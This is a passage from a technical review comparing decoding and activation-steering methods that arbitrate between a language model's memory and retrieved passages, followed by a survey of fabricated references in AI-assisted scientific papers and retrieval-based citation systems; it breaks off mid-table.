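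Telling models to check the passage made the results worse. Lai and Huang prompted them to judge the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or decline. On the older events, GPT-5.1 adopted 74.8% of the false answers, and o4-mini's rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

The likely cause is that this prompt gives priority to the passage. On a set of 902 recent events, giving the passage priority without asking for a check made the model adopt false answers more often, and adding the check reduced this. A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge first, recovered 83–99% of the right answers lost on the older events. It changed accuracy with true passages by less than a point.

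Rewording the prompt can therefore change a model's reliance on its documents more than DoLa did on Llama 3, and it requires no access to activations. Results from testing an internal method under a single prompt, such as one whose examples call for accepting every edit, may also not carry over to other prompts.

### How often the documents are right

A method that always favors memory, or always favors the document, will suit some collections of documents and not others. Pham and Tran express this as a formula. If π is the share of passages that are right, the average score of any method that does not take π into account is

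S(π) = π · S(right passages) + (1 − π) · S(wrong passages)

This is a straight line in π, so if one method does better on wrong passages and another does better on right ones, their lines cross at some value of π.

Results in *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) suggest where that point might lie. Qwen2.5 14B answered 91.5% of one set of questions correctly from memory, but only 42.0% when given misleading passages, even though the prompt warned that the passages might be wrong. A decoding method that favors the model's memory raised this to 77.0%. On another set of questions, with correct passages, the same method lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 70.8%. The 35.0-point gain on wrong passages and the 3.4-point loss on right ones balance when 3.4π = 35.0(1 − π), at π = 91%, so on these figures the method helps unless more than about 91% of passages are right.

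The real break-even point is probably lower. The model could answer 91.5% of the questions from memory in the set with misleading passages but only 37.2% in the set with correct ones, and favoring memory cannot recover an answer the model never learned. For questions about obscure or recent facts, which are the main reason to use retrieval, the gain on misleading passages could shrink to almost nothing while the loss on correct ones remains.

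*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) warns that the reverse correction, steering a model toward faithfulness to its context, may make it more susceptible to misleading context. A hospital that retrieves only from its current drug formulary might accept that risk, but a service that searches the open web has more reason to want a model that sometimes rejects retrieved text.

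## Internal methods built to work with retrieved evidence

Inference-Time Intervention and DoLa work the same way whether or not the prompt contains a document. Later methods take the document into account, some by changing the word scores and others by changing the activations. Most of them push the model to rely more on the document.

### Predicting with and without the passage

In context-aware decoding, the model predicts each word twice, once with the passage in the prompt and once without it. The rule favors words that the passage made more likely:

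score(w) = (1 + α) · log p₊(w) − α · log p₋(w)

Here p₊ is the prediction with the passage, p₋ is the prediction without it, and α sets the strength. At α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) traces the rule to contrastive decoding between two models.

Suppose a passage says Neptune was discovered in 1864, a misprint for 1846. The table uses made-up probabilities and allows only these two answers.

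| Year | Without the passage | With the passage | Contrast, α = 0.5 | Contrast, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1846 (right) | 95% | 58% | 27% | 9% |
| 1864 (misprint) | 5% | 42% | 73% | 91% |

The passage misprints 1846 as 1864, which makes the model less sure of the right year, but ordinary decoding would still write 1846. Context-aware decoding writes 1864 because the passage raised that year's probability. If the model had misremembered the year as 1864 and the passage had correctly given 1846, the same calculation would have corrected the model's error.

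Several refinements change when or how strongly the rule applies. *AdaCAD* (2024) reports that a fixed α works well when every passage conflicts strongly with the model's memory, but less well when the amount of conflict varies, so it sets the strength at each word from the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) boosts the passage only at words where it conflicts with the model's memory, and relies on memory elsewhere. Both methods should reduce needless changes to words on which the passage and memory agree. Neither would help with the Neptune example, because the passage and memory disagree most at the year, where both methods favor the passage.

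*Attribution-Guided Decoding* starts from a short list of likely words and picks the one that depends most on a part of the input the user has chosen. If that part is the passage, this method would probably also write 1864.

### Adding a middle layer

Layer Fused Decoding reverses the sign in DoLa's formula. DoLa subtracts an early layer's log-probabilities from the last layer's, while Layer Fused Decoding adds those of a layer i in the upper half of the model:

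score(w) = log q_N(w) + log qᵢ(w)

A word now needs support from both layers, and the method discards words to which layer i gives too little probability.

*LFD* builds on the odd finding that adding irrelevant documents to a prompt sometimes helps a model use the relevant one. To find out which layers use the documents, *LFD* deleted the answer from the passage and measured how much each layer of Llama 2 7B changed. Layers 1 to 14 changed little and layers 15 to 26 changed most. The difference shrank again in the last six layers, which *LFD* interprets as the model shifting from the passage to its own memory.

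For each word, the method reads out a prediction before and after the feed-forward network in each upper layer. It uses the layer where the two predictions differ least, on the theory that feed-forward networks store most of what the model learned in training.

The table shows accuracy on two sets of questions.

| Model | Natural Questions: ordinary | DoLa | Layer Fused | 2WikiMultihopQA: ordinary | DoLa | Layer Fused |
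|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57.5% | 58.1% | 59.5% | 29.0% | 25.5% | 31.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 61.4% | 63.6% | 53.9% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 52.5% | 37.6% | 54.1% | 26.1% | 28.0% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.2% | 71.7% | 73.8% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 63.0% |

Layer Fused Decoding beat ordinary decoding for every model on all four datasets in the study, but its gains on Qwen3, the newest model, were only 0.3 to 2.6 points. It took 24% longer per word than ordinary decoding, while DoLa took 18% longer.

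DoLa hurt performance far more here than it did with Llama 3 in the DeCoRe tests. On RGB, another set of questions with documents, it lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 82.3% to 50.3%. The setup may be partly responsible, because it let DoLa choose from all the layers instead of a range tuned to the task.

It is less clear that the method works for the reason given. Adding a randomly chosen layer raised Qwen3's accuracy on HotpotQA from 67.6% to 69.7%, and using the selected layer instead raised it to 70.2%, only 0.5 points more. The choice of layer mattered much more for DeepSeek on RGB, where the model scored 67.0% with a random layer and 82.7% with the selected one.

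The paper's example also fits the theory poorly. The question is which battle won Texas its independence, and the passage describes the Battle of San Jacinto as a fight that lasted 18 minutes. Ordinary decoding and DoLa both produced "18 minutes", while Layer Fused Decoding produced the name of the battle. The wrong answer came from the passage, so the method corrected a misreading rather than a memory that had overridden the evidence.

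Every prompt contained the right answer, so these tests don't show what the method does with a misprint in the passage. Because the method gives more weight to the layers that take in the passage, it could easily pick up the misprint too.

### One edit for two goals

In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a single activation edit that would improve both factuality and faithfulness. Their method, SPACE, builds on Inference-Time Intervention.

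1. Train probes on each attention head with two datasets, TruthfulQA for factuality and PDTB for faithfulness.
2. Keep the heads that rank near the top for both.
3. Cluster the activations from each dataset. Treat those that fall where the two sets of clusters overlap as good examples and the rest as bad ones.
4. Steer along the difference between the average good example and the average bad one.

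The table gives TruthfulQA's combined score for truth and informativeness.

| Method | DeepSeek 7B: PDTB | TruthfulQA | Qwen2 7B: PDTB | TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B: PDTB | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 59.5 | 26.5 | 54.8 | 17.4 | 57.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 15.6 | 49.3 | 33.2 | 50.8 | 20.0 | 54.2 |
| DoLa | 10.1 | 60.1 | 15.0 | 61.3 | 15.9 | 59.2 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 15.7 | 62.9 | 17.3 | 56.2 | 14.8 | 59.9 |
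| TruthX | – | – | – | – | 5.8 | 63.6 |
| SPACE | 23.0 | 71.9 | 44.6 | 75.8 | 26.1 | 67.1 |

Context-aware decoding raised the PDTB score and lowered the TruthfulQA score for all three models, and DoLa did the reverse. TruthX lowered the PDTB score the most, and it also had the largest drop in Bi and colleagues' tests with edited facts. Only SPACE clearly improved both scores for all three models.

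PDTB is a weak stand-in for faithfulness to retrieved evidence, though, because it involves no retrieval. It tests whether a model understands how the parts of a text relate to each other, for example whether one event is the reason for another. Its overall score is the product of three other scores, so a fall in any one lowers it. TruthX's fall comes almost entirely from the score for counterfactual questions, which went from 27.1% to 9.6%. The other two fell by less than four points.

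The comparison also favors SPACE because Wang and colleagues trained it on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest, whereas DoLa and context-aware decoding need no training. TruthfulQA's questions come without passages, so it is unclear what context-aware decoding contrasted on that benchmark. SPACE raised the PDTB score by 18.1 points for Qwen2, but by only 2.1 to 2.4 points for three other models.

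The paper includes a proof that activations serving both goals must exist. Let F be the set of factual activations and G the set of faithful ones. The proof assumes that for any v in F and any u in G, every mixture

w = λv + (1 − λ)u, with λ between 0 and 1

belongs to both sets. But a point that belongs to both sets is exactly what the proof is supposed to find. Taking any v and u and mixing them equally gives one immediately, so the page of geometry that follows adds nothing.

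The assumption is also far too strong, because it would make the sets of factual and faithful activations identical, leaving no trade-off for SPACE to resolve. At λ = 1 the mixture is v, so every factual activation would have to be faithful, and at λ = 0 it is u, so every faithful activation would have to be factual. The method may still work, but the case for it rests on the experiments.

### A direction for choosing the source

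SPACE tries to avoid choosing between the model's memory and the retrieved passage. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead found a direction that pushes a model toward one or the other. They gave each model questions such as "What is the capital of France?", both alone and after a false sentence, such as one naming Lyon as the capital. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly without the false sentence but incorrectly with it.

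At each layer, they averaged the activations at the last word of the prompt, separately for the two kinds of prompt. They chose the layer where the averages pointed in the most different directions and subtracted:

v = average without the passage − average with the passage

The edit adds αv to the activation h at the end of a new prompt. A positive α favors memory and a negative α favors the passage. The table shows how often each model gave the answer from the intended source on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer.

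| Model | Answer from memory, steered toward memory | Answer from passage, steered toward passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 → 56.8% | 49.4 → 55.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 → 54.6% | 36.7 → 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 → 80.9% | 52.6 → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 → 59.0% | 45.8 → 60.2% |

Steering toward memory had the larger effect in three of the four models. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) also steered models between copying and recall, but found copying easier to induce. The results may differ because Lou and colleagues tested only questions that the model could answer from memory.

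The same steering lowers accuracy when there is no conflict. On four sets of questions that Llama 3.1 had answered perfectly without a conflicting passage, steering toward the passage reduced accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7%. Steering toward memory reduced it to between 80.8% and 98.0%, which is surprising because memory already held the right answers. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* may help explain these side effects. It found that the most influential attention heads contribute to memory and context at once, so an edit aimed at one source may disturb the other.

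Some of the reported gains are also smaller than they look. When Lou and colleagues applied the NQ-Swap direction to Llama 3.1 on another dataset, MacNoise, the share of answers from memory rose from 46.7% to 72.4%, but the number of valid outputs fell from 1,047 to 749. Counting the missing outputs as failures reduces the 72.4% to about 52%. The same adjustment eliminates the increase in answers from memory on two of the other three datasets, but on ParaConflict the share still rises from 16% to 84%.

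Lou and colleagues also tested steering toward the passage on more practical tasks. The version of RGB they used has 100 questions with deliberately false passages, and a model scores by giving the false answer that the passage supports. Steering raised Llama 3.1's score from 62% to 82%, which means it gave about 20 more factually wrong answers. CRAG is closer to real retrieval, with web passages that may be outdated or only partly relevant, and there the four models gained between 1.1 and 2.5 points.

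Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, question how general such directions are. They point out that steering along a direction can work even if the unedited model doesn't use that direction to choose its source. To test whether models do use these directions, they paired prompts that gave the passage high or low authority and swapped the activation values along a learned direction between the two prompts. This reproduced 30–68% of the effect of authority in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, so they do appear to use them. But a direction learned on another task closed only 9% of the gap in source choice, compared with 57% for one learned on the same task.

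This is hard to reconcile with a single direction for all tasks. However, the two studies measure different things, since Lou and colleagues push activations as far as works best, while Shih and colleagues keep them within values that occur naturally. Lou and colleagues' transfer results are also uneven. On CounterFact, a set of edited facts, the NQ-Swap direction raised answers from memory by 3.2 points but answers from the passage by only 0.7.

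*TASK Memory* (2026), which concerns agents that save notes between tasks, warns that constantly pushing a model toward its prompt also makes it follow irrelevant notes. Its method decides for each note and question whether to push the model to adopt the note or to hold back. The paper also cites a test of storing facts as steering vectors instead of text, in which models used at most 15% of the facts cleanly, compared with 96–98% when the facts were in the prompt.

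### Features that fire on unsupported text

The directions above come from averages, so each may mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network designed to separate these concepts. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and many features in the dictionary correspond to something a person can recognize.

In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues found signals in a model's middle layers that its memory conflicts with the passage it was given. They used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to steer the model toward one or the other. Lou and colleagues compared this method with their own, which steers along a single direction, using Llama 3.1 on NQ-Swap. The SAE method did slightly better when steering toward memory (58.7% against 56.8%) and slightly worse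 when steering toward the passage (52.7% against 55.5%).

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses features mainly to detect unfaithful answers. Its detector, RAGLens, records each feature's highest value in an answer and keeps the 1,000 features most informative about whether people had marked the answer as unfaithful. It then adds up a separate learned effect for each. On answers that Llama 2 7B wrote from documents, RAGLens ranked an unfaithful answer above a faithful one 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the best competing method. Llama 2 7B did no better than chance when asked to reason about whether an answer was faithful.

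The detector does not always carry over to other kinds of text. When Xiong and colleagues trained it only on news summaries, its score on the first dataset fell to 53%.

One feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires just before the model writes a number or date that its document doesn't support. For example, it fires on "of" in "at the age of" when the document gives no age. In that case, setting the feature to zero made the model write "25", while raising it to 20 produced "an unspecified age". Xiong and colleagues suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that the detail may be invented. Strengthening a feature that predicts an error can reduce that error, so developers can't tell from detection alone whether to strengthen or suppress it.

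Other features activate too late to be useful as controls. One in Llama 2 13B typically activates on wrong opening hours only once the model is writing them. The distance between the signal and the error also varies, and the successful edits are selected examples, reported without a success rate.

Xiong and colleagues therefore used the detector's output to tell Llama 2 7B, in text, which words looked unsupported, and had it revise its answer. Human judges found hallucinations in 32 of 45 original answers and 25 of the revised ones. When three language models scored the full set of 450, the reductions were only 3.6 to 5.6 points. They did not compare this method with a plain request to revise, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt.

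### Letting the instruction decide

Users may want either the answer a document gives or the true answer. Intent-Guided Decoding uses the user's instruction to determine which one they want. Jin and colleagues used this method to recover answers that misleading passages had displaced.

For each word, the method combines three predictions: one from the user's full prompt, one from a prompt that tells the model to follow a relevant snippet of the passage, and one from the model's memory alone. The memory prediction is an average over three wordings of the question.

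p_final(w) ∝ p_user(w) · (p_passage(w) / p_memory(w))^λ

A positive λ favors the passage, and a negative one favors memory. The method sets λ in three steps.

1. Measure the conflict between the passage and memory predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Below 0.10 λ is zero, and it reaches full strength at 0.35.
2. Start with a fixed trust in the passage, 0.9 if the instruction is to follow it strictly and 0.3 if the instruction is to find the truth. Adjust this for how sharply each source's prediction favors a few words.
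3. Shrink λ if the favored source looks unreliable, because the snippet gives poor support for its answer or because the three memory prompts disagree.

If the two sources are equally confident and the conflict is strong, λ is proportional to 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 under the strict instruction and 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4 under the truth-seeking instruction. In the Neptune example, the probability of 1846 is 58% with the full prompt and 95% from memory. We can assume that the passage prompt gives the misprinted date, 1864, a probability of 90%. If we ignore the third step and set the maximum strength to 1, the probability of 1846 is 92% under the truth-seeking instruction, and the probability of 1864 is 98% under the strict instruction.

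Under the truth-seeking instruction, the method favors the passage's prediction only if its confidence score is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the score of the prediction from memory. Separately, the system replaces the whole answer with the one from memory if the memory prompts strongly and consistently favor it and the full prompt doesn't favor the passage's answer.

Jin and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Under the truth-seeking instruction, accuracy with false passages rose for every model on all three datasets, by 13.0 to 65.4 points. With correct passages, it fell by 0.6 to 7.2 points. Under the strict instruction, the models followed false passages at least as often as before, which is the intended behavior under that instruction.

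In ablations on Qwen2.5 14B, performance depended heavily on the instruction and on a stable memory. With false passages and the truth-seeking instruction, the full method averaged 73.7%. Removing the fixed trust levels lowered this to 63.1%, and using one memory prompt instead of three lowered it to 54.5%. The three memory prompts bring the total to five predictions for every word, so the method takes a lot of computation.

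GPT-5 located the right snippet in 99% of correct passages, compared with 83% for a simple keyword method, but final accuracy was slightly lower with GPT-5. Jin and colleagues think the keyword method's shorter snippets may work better with the rest of the system.

Even the full method replaced many errors with other errors. Across the datasets with false passages, the share of answers copied from the passage fell from 57.9% to 22.5%, and the share of correct answers rose from 25.8% to 58.3%. The rest were refusals or different wrong answers, as one would expect if some models did not reliably know the answers themselves. Mistral 7B, for example, could answer only 39.4% of the questions in one dataset from memory.

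A model's memory can't help it choose between two conflicting documents about something it never learned. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) built a test of this case from invented facts about companies. For each document, their method combines estimates of whether it contains enough to answer the question and whether it makes the model confident about its next word. They report that the method had the best average performance among those they compared, with the largest gains on the invented facts.

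This should filter out documents that are vague or off topic, but it can miss outdated ones. If last year's travel policy sets a hotel limit of $200 a night and this year's sets it at $250, both completely answer a question about the limit, and both can make the model confident.

### Which source is right

Suppose a retrieved passage gives Saturn more moons than a model gives without it. The passage may be right because astronomers discovered new moons after the model's training ended, or wrong because someone mistyped the number. If the model, question and passage are the same in both cases, the activations and word scores are too. Any rule that depends only on those activations and scores will give the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

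Internal signals can still help on average, because some false passages are implausible. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models rejected wildly wrong drug doses more often than slightly wrong ones. But these signals are little help with plausible errors, such as two swapped digits in a date, and they may count against a passage that accurately reports a surprising new discovery.

An astronomical catalogue, the date of the page or a published correction could distinguish between the two cases for Saturn. A decoding rule can use such evidence only after a search has put it in the prompt. For the hotel limit, the system would need to retrieve the date each policy took effect.

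## Factual accuracy in scientific and technical writing

References are the easiest part of a scientific text to check, because a bibliographic database can usually show whether a cited work exists. They are also a hard test of a model's memory, because a model can correctly report that a finding is well established and still be unable to name the paper's fourth author.

### References written from memory

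Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published biomedical papers and removed one reference from each. They asked 26 models from eight developers to supply the missing reference, with its authors, journal, year and an identifier. The models could not search the web. The researchers looked up every title in four indexes and sorted the 24,518 responses into four groups:

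- verifiable (30.9%): a real paper, with an identifier that leads to it
- partial match (12.0%): a real paper, but no identifier that leads to it
- fabricated (55.4%): a title that none of the indexes contains
- declined (1.7%): no reference given

Models often got details wrong even when they cited a real paper. Among the verifiable references, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. Models typically got the first author right and made up the others. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field, compared with 31.8% for the five models first released in 2026.

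| Model | Verifiable | Authors right, of verifiable | Every field right, of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated 13.0% of its responses, so Opus 4.8's low rate comes more from declining than from better recall. Its caution may still suit scientists, who can search for a missing reference more easily than they can retract a paper.

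In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself a fabrication from the published literature. Some of those passages may have no fitting paper, in which case declining would be the best answer, so fabrication rates for ordinary requests could be lower. However, the test counted a real paper as verifiable even if it had nothing to do with the passage. The 14.9% therefore measures bibliographic accuracy, and the share of references that a scientist could use may be smaller.

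### Distortion and invention

Whether a reference counts as fabricated or as a real one badly described depends on the matching rule. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and collected 69,557. He scored each reference from 0 to 100 against the closest database record, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on authors and year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. The hallucinated share under this rule ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

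Most references that score below that cutoff are probably real. Of the references Naser calls hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, and when he had another model search the web for 75 references in that band, it found 71 to be genuine. Only 6.0% of those he calls hallucinated, or about 2.5% of all references, scored below 30, meaning they resembled nothing in the databases. Lowering the cutoff to 65 reduces the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4% (calculated from his totals) and narrows the range across models to 9.3–23.8%.

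Topaz and colleagues applied a stricter standard to titles and acknowledged that a heavily reworded real title could be counted as fabricated. The tasks also differed, since Naser's models could choose any works they knew on a broad topic, while the biomedical models had to fill a specific gap. It is therefore unwise to compare the two studies' headline figures. Rao and Callison-Burch cite another study, which found rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models. The studies agree that the rate depends heavily on the choice of model.

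A newer model can be a worse choice. Naser's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. With the lower cutoff, the rate also falls between the two GPT models and rises between the two Claude models.

Rates also varied by discipline, from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, with biomedicine and climate science in between. Naser attributes this to access, since many AI papers are freely available online while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. He also reports that every model did worse on recent works than on foundational ones, with rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Both figures exceed his overall rate of 41.7%, so they can't describe the whole dataset, though the direction is plausible. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar drop on recent papers in models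 with web search. It was small for Gemini 3 Flash, which got 83.4% of fields right on those papers, and large for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 54.7%.

Invented references also tend to change from one attempt to the next. Naser could confirm 28.6% of the references that a model gave in only one of three attempts, compared with 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. Topaz and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Models given a passage that had once contained a fabricated reference almost never reproduced that reference and usually made up a different one.

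A lack of repetition is therefore a useful warning sign, and checking for it requires no access to activations. It is a crude filter, though, because keeping only repeated references would discard real ones that were not repeated, probably most often those to obscure papers. A database lookup takes little effort and checks more directly whether a reference is real.

### What gets into print

Authors could in principle catch all of these errors before publication. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the machine learning conference and confirmed 100 hallucinated references in 53 of them. Three or more reviewers had read each paper. One reference credited a real paper on web agents to "John Doe and Jane Smith" and gave an identifier that led to a different article. GPTZero sells detection tools,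 but a member of its staff checked each flagged reference by hand and the company published the list.

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references by their main fault. He judged that 66 were entirely invented and 27 mixed real and false details. Four attached a real identifier to the wrong work, two contained unfilled placeholders, and one had a plausible title that matched nothing. He classified the references alone, relying partly on GPTZero's notes, so the exact split is uncertain.

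The NeurIPS board gave a milder interpretation, which Goldman (2026) quotes in full in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The board notes that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, and that an author may have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the entry. That could easily produce the 27 mixtures, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 66 references that Ansari could not connect to any real work.

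One fake reference in a NeurIPS paper that GPTZero flagged is identical to a reference in an earlier preprint on a technique called NFL-BA. The preprint appears to be an earlier version of the same paper, so the authors more likely carried the reference over from their own draft. Ansari instead suggests, based on the match, that the reference came from a model's training data.

Comparisons over time suggest that language models are responsible for many of the nonexistent references in recent papers. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) checked the proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences from 2021 and 2025. It found no references with nonexistent titles in the 2021 proceedings, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings, spread across 13 of 353 papers. None of the papers acknowledged using AI to generate references, although all four conferences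 required authors to disclose AI use. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined a larger set of language processing conferences and found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated citations from 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

For one of the fake references that Bienz and colleagues found, someone had uploaded an unfinished paper with the same title and empty figures to ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers. The upload date was the submission deadline of the paper that cited it. A checker that accepts any web page with a matching title would have passed this reference.

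For biomedicine, the best-known figures come from an audit that Topaz and several of the same colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that the researchers compared each reference in 2.5 million open-access papers with the record for its identifier, then searched four databases for the titles that didn't match. They found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million. The share of papers containing at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

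That is a tenfold rise in the share of affected papers. The twelvefold rise reported in many headlines is in the number of fabricated references per paper. About 91% of the affected papers had one or two, though in one paper on urinary surgery 18 of 30 references were fabricated. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works, reported that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

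A second large audit produced much higher numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and a sample of PubMed Central, the archive that the *Lancet* audit also used. Formatting errors and database gaps had always left some titles unmatched, so the researchers counted only the excess over the rate before language models became common. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences and law. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

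Papers in the PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means nearly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the rate the *Lancet* audit found at the end of 2025, which was 51 per 10,000.

Much of this gap probably comes from which references each audit could check. Practical Neurology notes that the *Lancet* audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers and never measured how many fabrications it missed, although it did estimate that 91% of its flags were correct. Invented references often have no identifier, or one that leads nowhere, so the audit would not have counted them. Zhao and colleagues could include such references, but their estimate assumes that nothing else raised the unmatched rate after 2022. If authors also began citing more reports, datasets or very new preprints that the databases lack, some of those would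 count as hallucinations. The researchers did try to filter out nonacademic sources, and they found higher rates in fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing. The *Lancet* figure looks like a minimum, and the true number could be many times larger.

Journals remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Some of these may be real works that the databases don't list, which an editor would have no reason to remove.

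Invented references may not be the largest problem. CIDRAP reports that, according to the *Lancet* team, systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journal articles. By comparison, only one paper in 277 had fabricated references. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the audit "low-hanging fruit". He said that real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem that nobody can yet detect well.

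### Retrieving papers before writing

A literature system can avoid most invented references by letting the model cite only papers it has retrieved. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) does this with 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word blocks.

1. OpenScholar retrieves the 100 closest blocks for a question, and adds results from Semantic Scholar and a web search.
2. A second model ranks these passages by relevance and keeps the best ten.
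3. The main model writes a draft in which each citation points to one of the passages.
4. The model writes up to three comments on its own draft, searches again if a comment identifies a gap, and revises.
5. Finally, the model checks whether the passages support each claim that needs a source, and adds citations where they are missing.

Asai and colleagues measured citation recall and precision. Recall is the share of citation-worthy claims that are supported by their citations. Precision is the share of citations that support their sentence and add something to it. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the two and reaches 100 only if both are perfect.

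| System | Computer science | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 31.1 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o in OpenScholar | 39.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval | 26.1 | 38.0 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for OpenScholar | 47.9 | 50.8 | 56.8 |

When GPT-4o cited papers from memory, it invented 78–90% of them. Its scores were so close to zero that even the real papers must rarely have supported the text. The comparison somewhat favors retrieval, because the researchers checked citations from memory against the papers' abstracts only, while the retrieval systems could cite a specific passage from the body of a paper.

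Retrieval largely solved the problem of citing papers that don't exist, but only about half solved the problem of citing papers that don't support the claims. An F1 score of 50 is far below what a careful author would accept. OpenScholar's additional steps raised GPT-4o's score by 8 to 22 points over plain retrieval. The small Llama model, after training on the system's own outputs, beat GPT-4o in two of the three fields. PaperQA2, another literature system that relies on GPT-4o, scored 48.0 in computer science and about 56 in the other two fields.

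Better citations did not always come with better answers. On computer science questions, graded mainly against points listed by experts, GPT-4o scored 45.0 without retrieval, 52.4 with retrieval and 57.7 in OpenScholar. But on questions about single papers, the overlap between its answers and the reference answers fell from 21.2 to 18.3 with retrieval. Revision can also make answers worse. When Asai and colleagues used the pipeline to produce training data, the model that compared drafts rated the first version above the final one about 20% of the time, because of overediting or repetition.

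Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that the system has since been published in *Nature*, but these scores come from 2024 models. Newer models would probably do better at the last step, which depends on careful reading. They may need retrieval less for famous papers, but they would still need it for papers published after their training.

The final step also has a built-in weakness, because the model adds citations to sentences it has already written. It looks for support for a claim instead of deriving the claim from a source, so it may accept a passage that is on the same topic but doesn't support the claim. Pagadala and colleagues found that search agents often repeat an earlier mistake when the passages are relevant but don't contain the answer.

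### Steering and layer contrast on technical material

Internal corrections have less stored knowledge to draw on here than on trivia questions, particularly in small models. In the biomedical test, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, about the size of the models in most steering experiments, gave a verifiable reference in only 0.9% of its responses. The version with 235 billion parameters did so in 12.9%. If steering failed to improve the smaller model's references, that would be weak evidence about its effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which named a real paper with a working identifier more than three-quarters of the time.

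The closest results come from tasks other than scientific writing. LITO's steering barely helped on science exam questions. Active layer contrast reduced the rate of invented software packages, which is more encouraging because a package, like a reference, either exists or doesn't. The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained caught most of the invented details in medical answers, but probes only detect errors and don't correct them.

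None of these three experiments combined an internal correction with a citation check. CTRLA combines steering with retrieval, but the tests of its steering used general-knowledge questions. The small gain on those questions is weak evidence that steering would help with a manuscript, where the model also has to describe a source correctly and not go beyond its findings.

### Five ways for a cited sentence to be wrong

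Suppose a sentence in a review article cites a trial as evidence that a drug prevents migraine and reduces attacks by 42%. The sentence could be wrong in five ways.

| Error | What a reader would find | Most promising correction |
|---|---|---|
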